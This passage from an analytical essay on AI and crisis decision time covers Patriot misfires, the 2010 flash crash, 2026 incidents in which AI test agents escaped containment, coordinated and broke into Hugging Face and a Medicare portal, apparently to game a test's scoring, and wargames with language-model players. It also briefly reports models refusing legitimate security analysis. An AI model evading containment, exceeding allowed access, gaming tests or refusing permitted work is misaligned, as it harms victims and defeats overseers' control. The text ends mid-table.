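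The tests provide much less evidence about choosing a target. In AISI's simulations, experts have built a network that contains a route to the goal, and the model has to find it. Someone who wants to shut down a port must first learn which computers run the cranes, whether staff can operate the cranes by hand and how long repairs would take. A model might help with this research, but some of the answers are not on any network. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in at only four to six decision points, according to *BlueSTAR*.

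Predicting an attack's effect is probably the hardest part to speed up. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", concerns industrial equipment, and the newer Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. This suggests a risk to factories and power stations, but it doesn't show that the model could predict what else would fail in a real city. An AI system might therefore do damage quickly, while both governments needed days to find out how much. The attacking government might take longer, since the broken equipment would be in the other country.

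### A minute to decide over Iraq

Automated air defence has a longer record than AI hacking, including some well-documented mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, about a week later, a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, treats them as a lesson in what can go wrong with highly automated weapons.

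The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. Its inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. That might have taken only seconds. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile would have hit their radar while they waited.

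FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery also had little outside information, because a problem with its communications equipment meant it was operating in "autonomous mode". The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power. The American investigation blamed the transponder and found no negligence by the crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry also faulted the rules and the software's loose criteria for recognising a missile.

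The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the 2003 Iraq war, almost certainly all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Friendly sorties therefore outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have raised about nine false alarms. About half of its alarms would then have been false, even though it had classified about 99.98 percent of flights correctly.

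This problem would be worse in a crisis short of war, when nearly everything on the radar is harmless. The sky around Taiwan would be full of airliners, patrols and drones, and there might be no missiles at all. A crew that had learned to trust its software would be relying on it when its alarms were most likely to be false.

SpaceNews' *Congress Wants More Details on Missile Defense Work* reports that two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 but did not fire. The Defense Science Board describes an American aircraft, apparently the same one, firing on a Patriot battery that seemed to be an enemy's. The radar's mistake led to the pilot's, but both belonged to the same country, which could resolve the matter without a hotline.

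The Board concluded that operators needed more oversight and control of the system's major actions. But the system had an automatic protocol because a crew facing many missiles at once may be unable to judge each one.

### Ships, drones and distance

A ship can have even less time than the Patriot crew. The Earth's curvature hides a missile that flies close to the water, and the distance at which a radar can first see it is roughly

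distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres.

A radar 20 metres up can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 92 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second, it arrives in about 28 seconds. These times are calculated, not recorded in real engagements, and an aircraft overhead could detect the missile much earlier. Still, such short warning times are why navies build defences that can fire automatically. Shooting down a missile this way need not escalate a crisis, but the software might mistake a harmless aircraft for a missile, or a captain might order his own attack before the first missile arrives.

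Drones in Ukraine have so far mostly used a narrower kind of autonomy. In 2024 and 2025, some attack drones could steer themselves through the last stretch of a flight after a pilot had picked a target, much as a "fire and forget" missile does. They could therefore still hit the target when jamming cut the radio link. A small drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds, but its battery limits it to nearby targets. A land war in which both sides already mean to shoot is also weak evidence of how two navies at peace would handle a mistake.

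Larger moves take longer because forces have to cross the Pacific. The table gives straight-line distances to Taipei and the shortest plausible travel times for a ship at 30 knots and an aircraft at 900 kilometres per hour.

| Starting point | Distance to Taipei | Ship | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okinawa | 640 km | 12 hours | 45 minutes |
| Guam | 2,750 km | 2 days | 3 hours |
| Hawaii | 8,100 km | 6 days | 9 hours |

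Real journeys would take longer, since crews must prepare and aircraft must refuel. The governments would therefore have days to talk while reinforcements travelled from Hawaii, much as they did while the *Nimitz* was on its way in 1996. A missile fired across the Taiwan Strait, however, would take only a few minutes to arrive. Washington may also feel it has less time to decide, because China's forces are already there, while American reinforcements that leave on the third day arrive on the ninth.

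### The flash crash of 2010

The flash-war argument takes its name from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the best-documented case of automated systems driving one another out of control. Major US share indexes, already down that day, fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the US market regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

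The 2010 Flash Crash started when a fund manager wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, to protect against falling prices. The manager used a program that sold in proportion to the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and then began passing them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

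| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The selling program starts |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-Mini's price falls by more than 5 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts |
| 2:45:28 | The price drops 12.75 points in about half a second, and an automatic safeguard stops trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |

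The time of the last sharp drop comes from the Senate testimony of Duffy (2010), who led CME Group, which owns the exchange. The other times come from the regulators' report, some of them as reported in Mother Jones (2010) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

During the five-second pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers return. It has an interest in defending its own safeguard, but the regulators gave much the same account. The seller's program kept selling for more than five minutes as the market rose, while buyers returned because they had a moment to notice how cheap the contracts were.

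Part of this carries over to war. The safeguard worked in time because the exchange had installed it in advance, so nobody had to decide at 2:45:28 whether to use it. It also lasted only five seconds. If a glint of sunlight set off Altmann and Sauer's drone swarms, a five-second pause in firing might be enough for their sensors to show that nobody had attacked.

But, as Scharre pointed out, nobody can halt a battle the way CME halted trading. Even in finance, CME's pause in E-Mini trading did not prevent a second crisis, in individual shares, that began at about 2:45. Stopping trading in a share everywhere required a regulator with power over all of the markets. In June the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes on every US market if its price moves by 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked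 May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Bad trades are also easier to undo, because an exchange can cancel them. Traders had a reason to come back, since low prices attract buyers. A damaged fleet has no similar appeal to a rival, though it might draw further attacks. Either military could still program its weapons to stop after a set number of shots and ask for permission to continue. The Pentagon's limits on the time and area of an engagement are already a partial step towards this. But if only one side stopped, it would be exposed to the other's fire while it waited, so its commanders would probably want to know that the other side's weapons had the same rule. They can't easily check that, because a software update could remove the rule overnight.

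A pause also works best when there is a mistake to discover. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee to the regulators thought the five-second stop had worked well in 2010 but might be too short if important news was driving prices down. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the battery had waited a little longer, because the aircraft was harmless. If one side means to attack, a few seconds' delay might only help it finish.

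## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026: how long people took to notice and report them

Tests and simulations can measure how fast machines act, but decision time also depends on how long people take to understand what the machines did. Since late 2025 several companies have reported break-ins by AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little or no supervision. In the two best-documented cases, the agents did their work within about an hour and over a long weekend, and the victims learned whose agents they were nine days and twelve weeks later, respectively.

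### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

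The attack was busiest on Saturday 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), agents carried out 7,677 of about 17,600 recovered actions that day, and by 22:43 UTC they had administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's internal systems. The company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

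| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity by test agents, and staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to take the software that the agents had compromised offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
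| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI concerns agents inside its own systems |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

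OpenAI therefore had an alert two weeks before the attack. Its responders traced the activity to the right test, investigated it and concluded that the test could continue. They took the problem more seriously after the second alert, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand what the agents' messages to one another meant. An alarm raised within minutes doesn't shorten recognition time much if the person who reads it thinks it is routine.

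It isn't clear when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the Saturday. But Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. Both may be partly right, because several of its security tools produced warnings during the attack but nobody put them together in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning pages someone within minutes "any day of the week", so the weekend probably slowed its response.

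Once Hugging Face understood that it had a problem, its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which they said took hours instead of the usual days. They lost some time at first because the American commercial models they tried refused to process real attack code, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run themselves. Within about three days they knew roughly what had happened, but not which model had powered the attack or who had been running it.

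OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the attack on Hugging Face to the agents in OpenAI's network partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned agents that were getting deeper into OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face. While following it up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Once the companies compared this evidence, they made the connection within a day. They had been in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was then asking only as a worried customer.

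The dates for what OpenAI knew and when come from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, but their investigation did not cover how it handled the incident. Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* carries a Reuters account that is based partly on anonymous sources and broadly agrees with OpenAI's dates. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the account contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to name them.

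Working out why the agents attacked took longest. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' recorded reasoning and thought the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. They published this on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, but a government that suspects spying would want to know what the intruder was looking for.

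### The Australian Medicare portal

In the second case a government was the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Australia's government tabled in parliament in November 2026. Between about four and five in the morning of Friday 19 June, Australian time (18 June in American accounts), an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and read some files that were not public. The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days later, after three delays.

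The first delay lasted up to 54 days. OpenAI did not notice the break-in when it happened. The company found it while searching old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August.

The second was OpenAI's silence for another 29 days. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone. He said it had since learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). This supports making an early call, since OpenAI's wish to know more first delayed its call to the Australians by four weeks.

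For the last nine days, the matter was with the Australian government. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. After the weekend, on Tuesday 15 September, they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The Directorate contacted OpenAI the next day and then helped arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco for five days later. The minister's office told the prime minister's office on Saturday 19 September.

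Part of this slowness was reasonable. Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact because the agent had not reached patient records, and officials would surely have passed on a warning about a power station faster. But nobody could rate the email before opening it. The breach also mattered far more politically than its technical rating suggested. When Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced it on 24 September, he called it "obviously unacceptable", and the government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported that he also expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Officials who sort incidents by damage might be just as slow to tell their leaders about a minor intrusion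 by a rival's software, and the leaders might care about it much more.

The tabled messages also show that on 18 September officials were worried OpenAI would disclose the incident before the government was ready. The agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. Chinese officials resented early American statements about the 2001 collision, and in an AI incident a private company could speak publicly before either government does.

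Australia learned of the breach from the email. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it.

### Other cases

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A few days later, CNA reported that agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests (*OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, 2026). Ofonagoro traced incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to one outside supplier (*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed an incident that had happened during a test in May.

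Unlike these accidents, the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was deliberate, and Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company said it detected the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent, closing accounts and notifying victims. It could move faster than OpenAI did in June and July 2026 partly because the spies were using Anthropic's own service, which it was already monitoring for misuse. A developer cannot monitor a model this way when someone has downloaded it and runs it privately. Anthropic still took about two months to tell the public.

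Detection was much faster in a later incident, according to a complaint that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November. On 20 September 2026, an agent in a training run allegedly got out of its restricted environment and reached an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the allegation that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim. If it is right, OpenAI had cut detection time from weeks to minutes since the summer, but people still took two hours to act. In the border example, Southland's government had only three hours between understanding the attack and its army's deadline.

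Some later cases were no easier to trace. In November Google reported what it thought was the first fully automated criminal attack, in which agents found and exploited software flaws and hit French media, entertainment and education websites. Google called the hackers Russian-speaking because their technical documents were in Russian, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), which relays Politico. From that evidence alone, the French government could not know whether to contact Moscow.

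Investigators can also be too busy to take new cases. Reuters surveyed 16 technology, insurance and security companies about October 2026, which some specialists called "Black October", and most reported 30 to 100 percent more attacks than a year earlier or in other months of 2026. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports that on 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as in the first half of the year. Rapid7, however, counted 41 percent more attacks but no more critical ones, and Huntress and Sophos saw no rise in cases. A government that relies on private investigators might wait longer for an answer during such a month, though they would presumably give priority to a national emergency.

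### The gaps

The table puts the dates side by side. A dash means that the date is uncertain.

| Case | Machines acted | Developer knew | Victim told whose agents or model it was | Public learned | From first act to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July of the attack, 21 July of OpenAI's part | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's part |
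| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | – | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Google's test | May 2026 | – | – | September | 3 to 5 months |
| Espionage campaign | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September | Within about ten days of detection | 13 November | About 2 months or more |

In the two cases with full dates, recognition took far longer than the attack. The Medicare agent's attack took about an hour, and a government agency opened the email explaining it 84 days later. The Hugging Face intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and the victim knew who was responsible after nine days. If W had been a few days in either case, D would have been negative.

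But W was not a few days, because no government retaliated or was about to. Nobody had a strong reason to hurry, so these gaps may be longer than they would be in an emergency. The day OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence suggests that people who want an answer can sometimes get one within hours. Military networks also tend to have people watching them around the clock, while Hugging Face apparently did not over a weekend. None of these incidents took place during a military crisis between the United States and China, when officials would be more alert and quicker to suspect the worst.

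The selection of cases may bias the gaps either way. Companies disclosed most of them, sometimes under pressure, and California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had made only 27 public. Some undisclosed incidents may have been so brief that nobody thought them worth announcing, which would make typical recognition faster than the table suggests. The table also omits breaches that nobody has noticed, which would bias it the other way. OpenAI was still looking for old breaches in October. Kwon said the company was reviewing tests back to November 2025, and it was using around 7,000 processors to search about 50 petabytes of data. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

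According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation into why agents misbehaved could take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower first inquiry could give outsiders the basic facts sooner. For two governments trying to avoid escalation, those facts would be whose agents were involved, whether anyone had ordered the attack and whether it had stopped.

### If the victim had been Chinese

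In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked his readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese, and thought the result would have been an international crisis. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese state research institute that weekend instead of Hugging Face, their last action would have come at 22:14 on Monday 13 July in Beijing. What could Washington have told the Chinese government the next day?

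If the victim had been a Chinese institute, the US government would probably not have known that anything had happened. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the authorities before OpenAI contacted it, but a Chinese institute would not have called the FBI. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noted that the date of Hugging Face's report to the authorities was not public. In the American case, the US government may have learned that AI agents had attacked a company days before anyone could tell it whose they were. In the Chinese case, it might first have heard of the attack when China summoned the American ambassador.

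Beijing would have had evidence by then, and much of it would have seemed to implicate the United States. Hugging Face's investigators eventually found the name of an OpenAI server in their material, and the agents had staged the attack from a container on an American cloud service. Hundreds of agents had worked together, a scale that might suggest a state was responsible. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a human attacker could sell. To an AI company that was a clue that the attacker was not an ordinary criminal, but to a Chinese ministry it would look a lot like the work of an American intelligence agency.

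The table lists some things Washington might have said.

| Statement on 14 July | Did Washington have grounds for it? | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| "Our government did not order this" | Yes, once it had asked its own agencies | It fits OpenAI's account |
| "No American system was involved" | No | OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| "It was an accident" | No, since it didn't know who was responsible | OpenAI said the models' actions were unintended |
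| "It is over" | Only as far as Beijing could confirm it | OpenAI's agents were still breaking into its own systems on 19 July |
| "We don't know yet, we are asking our companies, and we ask you to hold" | Yes | Kwon later said partial information was better than silence |

Officials who had checked with their own agencies might be tempted to give the second answer, a denial, because they might honestly believe it. Six days later they would have had to retract it. After the Belgrade bombing, American officials took five weeks to prepare an explanation and never had to retract it, yet Chinese officials did not believe it. An explanation that began with a false denial would be even harder to believe, particularly because the true story was that software had attacked a Chinese institute to cheat on a test.

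The contact condition shows how little time the honest answer would have had to work. Count from 11 July and suppose, purely for illustration, that Beijing planned to retaliate on 15 July, so that W is 4 days. R is 9 days for both governments if Washington learned the truth when OpenAI did. Then

D = W − R = 4 − 9 = −5 days

and a call that waited for the facts would come at least five days too late. Allowing half a day for officials to meet, roughly what it took in the three earlier crises, W would have to be at least 9.5 days.

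A call made without the facts could still have come in time. If Chinese officials had contacted Washington on 14 July, *s* would be 3 days, and with the same half day for contact

*s* + C = 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 days

which leaves 12 hours before the retaliation. If Beijing had first taken three days to settle its position, as Freeman's account of the Chinese system suggests it might, the exchange would have come on 17 July, two days too late. Washington could not have shortened this by calling first, since it would not have known there was anything to call about. The AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September did not exist yet, and it would have helped only if the Chinese side had chosen to use it.

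Those 12 hours might have been more useful if the Chinese officials had passed on what they had seen. If they had sent an OpenAI server name and a list of stolen credentials to the right people in San Francisco, the match that the two companies made on 20 July might have come within a day. Recognition would then have taken about four days instead of nine, still slightly too long, but close enough for a government to postpone a deadline. A state institute would have been much more reluctant to share this information than Hugging Face was, because doing so would reveal what its defenders could and could not see. Hugging Face also recovered some of its best evidence, the agents' own logs, from the container on the American cloud service. If Chinese investigators had done the same, American officials might have seen a Chinese break-in at an American company before they had heard of the original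 break-in.

A pause would have been easier to accept because the attack on the institute had ended on Monday night. But the institute would have ended it by cutting off the agents, and OpenAI did not stop the tests until its investigation of the 19 July alert. On 14 July, Washington therefore could not have promised Beijing that nothing more would happen.

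## Wargames, simulations and experiments on decisions under time pressure

No American or Chinese leader has had to decide how to respond to an attack by the other country's runaway software, so researchers study such decisions through invented scenarios. In some studies, officials and experts play a wargame, in which teams act as governments and a set of rules or an umpire determines the consequences. In others, language models play the governments, or members of the public answer questions about an imaginary attack.

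A wargame can represent time pressure in three ways. The organisers can give the players twenty real minutes to decide. The scenario can have a port due to fall in two days, while the players have all afternoon to discuss it. The rules can let automated weapons fire several times before any player may speak. Researchers can learn how people decide in a hurry only from the first method, and what machine speed might do to a crisis only from the third.

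### Crises with autonomous weapons

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which players could set how autonomous their weapons were. Players used these settings to show resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

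How players used the autonomy settings matters as much as the speed. A government that makes its weapons more autonomous to look determined shortens the time to respond just when it wants the other side to reconsider. But this was one exploratory game, with no slower version for comparison. It shows that players can escalate unintentionally this way, but not how often they would.

CNAS ran a tabletop exercise with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. According to the news site Breaking Defense, the expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and unmanned ships even if China refused, or agreed and then broke them. They thought the rules would still reduce the risk of accidents and algorithm-driven escalation. This partly answers the worry that a military with cautious weapons would be at the mercy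 of a rival with less cautious ones. But it is only the participants' opinion, and a navy gives up much less by following rules for avoiding collisions than by holding its fire.

Other games test whether autonomous weapons would help win a war. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports on a game about long-range underwater drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The drones looked promising for surveillance before the fighting, for dealing with mines and for swarming attacks in narrow waters, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues changed the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would perform in small land battles (*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). These games provide little evidence about whether leaders could stop a war, but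 their results could affect how much time leaders have, because a navy that used drones as Garlauskas suggests would have them in contested waters before a crisis began.

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, members of two House committees played a wargame about Taiwan against an AI agent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, organised the exercise and describes it in *Red Kraken*. The members played the US government, and the agent, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played China's. The game is set in the summer of 2027, when the Chinese military has in effect quarantined Taiwan and US intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that American forces need to mobilise.

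Each side spread a limited supply of tokens over ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that plans cargo movements, and needed a lead of three tokens to win a target. In three moves, the agent attacked West Coast ports, then the software and IT companies that shippers rely on, and finally the data behind AI-enabled logistics. The first attack disrupted the ports for three to five days.

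This is almost the opposite of a flash war, because the attacker gains by using up Washington's time. Senior officials have to work out whether Beijing is sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one while the Chinese military continues its operation. In the border example's terms, the attack lengthens R while the response window is already running. However, the game's rules set the length of the disruption, and the members divided up tokens rather than negotiating. CSIS recommends that later games vary the warning time. It also says the agent mimicked Beijing well, but no Chinese official was there to confirm this, and CSIS was asking Congress to pay for more such games.

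### After a misfire

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame closer to an AI accident. Its 214 players had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds, and they formed 48 teams that played senior US officials advising the president. In the scenario, set in 2026, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the group's commander wants permission to use a new AI-enabled defence system. The system is 25 to 30 percent more effective when it fires without human approval, because it can engage targets faster.

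The organisers told some teams that the system had judged threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and told others 95 to 99 percent. They also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Each team then recommended rules on when to fire. The president authorised the system regardless of the team's recommendation, and three days later in the scenario it opened fire on the militia boats and caused heavy Chinese casualties.

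Before planning a response, each team received one of two accounts of what China did next. In one, Xi Jinping had said in a secret speech that the time was ripe for reunification, and Beijing claimed control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. In the other, Beijing announced exercises and expressed outrage but called for calm, and its boats withdrew.

The teams' choices after the accident depended on which account they had received. But the rules on firing they had set earlier did not differ significantly with the system's accuracy or the crew's training. Experts who knew that the weapon might misjudge nearly a third of threats apparently set much the same rules as experts who thought it almost never erred. With only about 24 teams on each side, the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference.

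Lamparth and colleagues found that 94 percent of teams that acted aggressively in the first move also did so in the second, compared with 65 percent of teams that had started with restraint. These figures make the experts look more warlike than they were, because the researchers classed gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo by deterrence as aggressive, and in the second move counted only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective.

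The effect of China's behaviour in this game suggests that officials would notice restraint after an accident and adjust to it, which is encouraging for de-escalation by leaders. But officials can adjust only if the other side shows restraint before anyone retaliates, and the organisers had scripted China's response.

### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Lamparth's co-authors, has run a long series of games about cyber operations. She told The Record that she generally puts people in groups of four to six and gives them roles such as head of state or finance minister. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a game with 580 players to test what governments do when cyberattacks threaten nuclear forces. Some teams could attack the other side's nuclear command systems, some had weaknesses in their own, and others were in both positions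 or neither.

Schneider and colleagues found that teams' fear about their own cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive for pre-emptive nuclear use, which is evidence against the idea that uncertainty pushes governments to strike first. They thought the greater danger came from teams that were too confident in their own cyber weapons and so attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. A second danger was that vulnerable teams authorised responses in advance or automated them.

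This makes a panicked first strike in the opening minutes of a cyber incident seem less likely. But a government that delegates because it fears losing contact with its forces will have less time to decide in the next incident.

The answer may also depend on how a country has built its network. *Cyber operations and nuclear stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that highly centralised command nodes can give governments a reason to escalate deliberately, while complex and entangled networks make inadvertent escalation more likely. A game that gives every team the same network cannot test this difference.

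### Language models as players

Experts are hard to gather and can play only a few wargames, while a language model can play hundreds. Lamparth and colleagues note that when the US military tried replacing human players with computer models long ago, play became more "rational" but also included more nuclear use.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. All five models escalated in some games, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few games included nuclear strikes. These models are now several generations old, and no people played the same game for comparison.

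Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams of advisers in the misfire scenario. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three were more likely than people to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon pick targets for a human to approve. Whether a model was more aggressive than the experts depended on the action.

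When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the instructions, one of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing at Chinese vessels. Yet the choices did not change significantly when they described every adviser on a team as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed, and the researchers called their discussions a "farcical harmony".

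*Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a December 2024 exercise at George Mason University that simulated a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The people consistently escalated and signalled that they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. As the game went on, the people shifted their attention from immediate provocations to longer-term strategy, but the AI team kept much the same priorities throughout. These results differ from those of the earlier studies, which used different models, instructions and scenarios, so the difference may be due more to game design than to how cautious AI systems are.

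*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) found that the language of a prompt can affect a model's decisions in a wargame. Nine models played a country competing with a rival for a resource called "oranium". Every model received the same history of nine rounds and then chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. The researchers changed only the language of the prompt. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked them directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

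A model's moves in a wargame are weak evidence about what leaders would do. A model has no career to lose or city to protect, and an American president would not become more or less willing to use nuclear weapons because an adviser had switched languages. The moves are better evidence about the advice leaders might get, because analysts may consult chatbots, as the one who misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo did. A model used that way is a problem if its advice changes after a small change in wording.

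### Do deadlines change how the games end?

The most detailed recent games between models include crises both with and without a deadline. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. In nine of them, the story had no deadline, though play stopped after 40 turns at most. In the other 12, the story said the crisis would be decided by a certain turn.

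In each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them for his own analysis, giving 450 to the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon, 850 to a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 to all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

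| | 9 games without a deadline | 12 games with a deadline |
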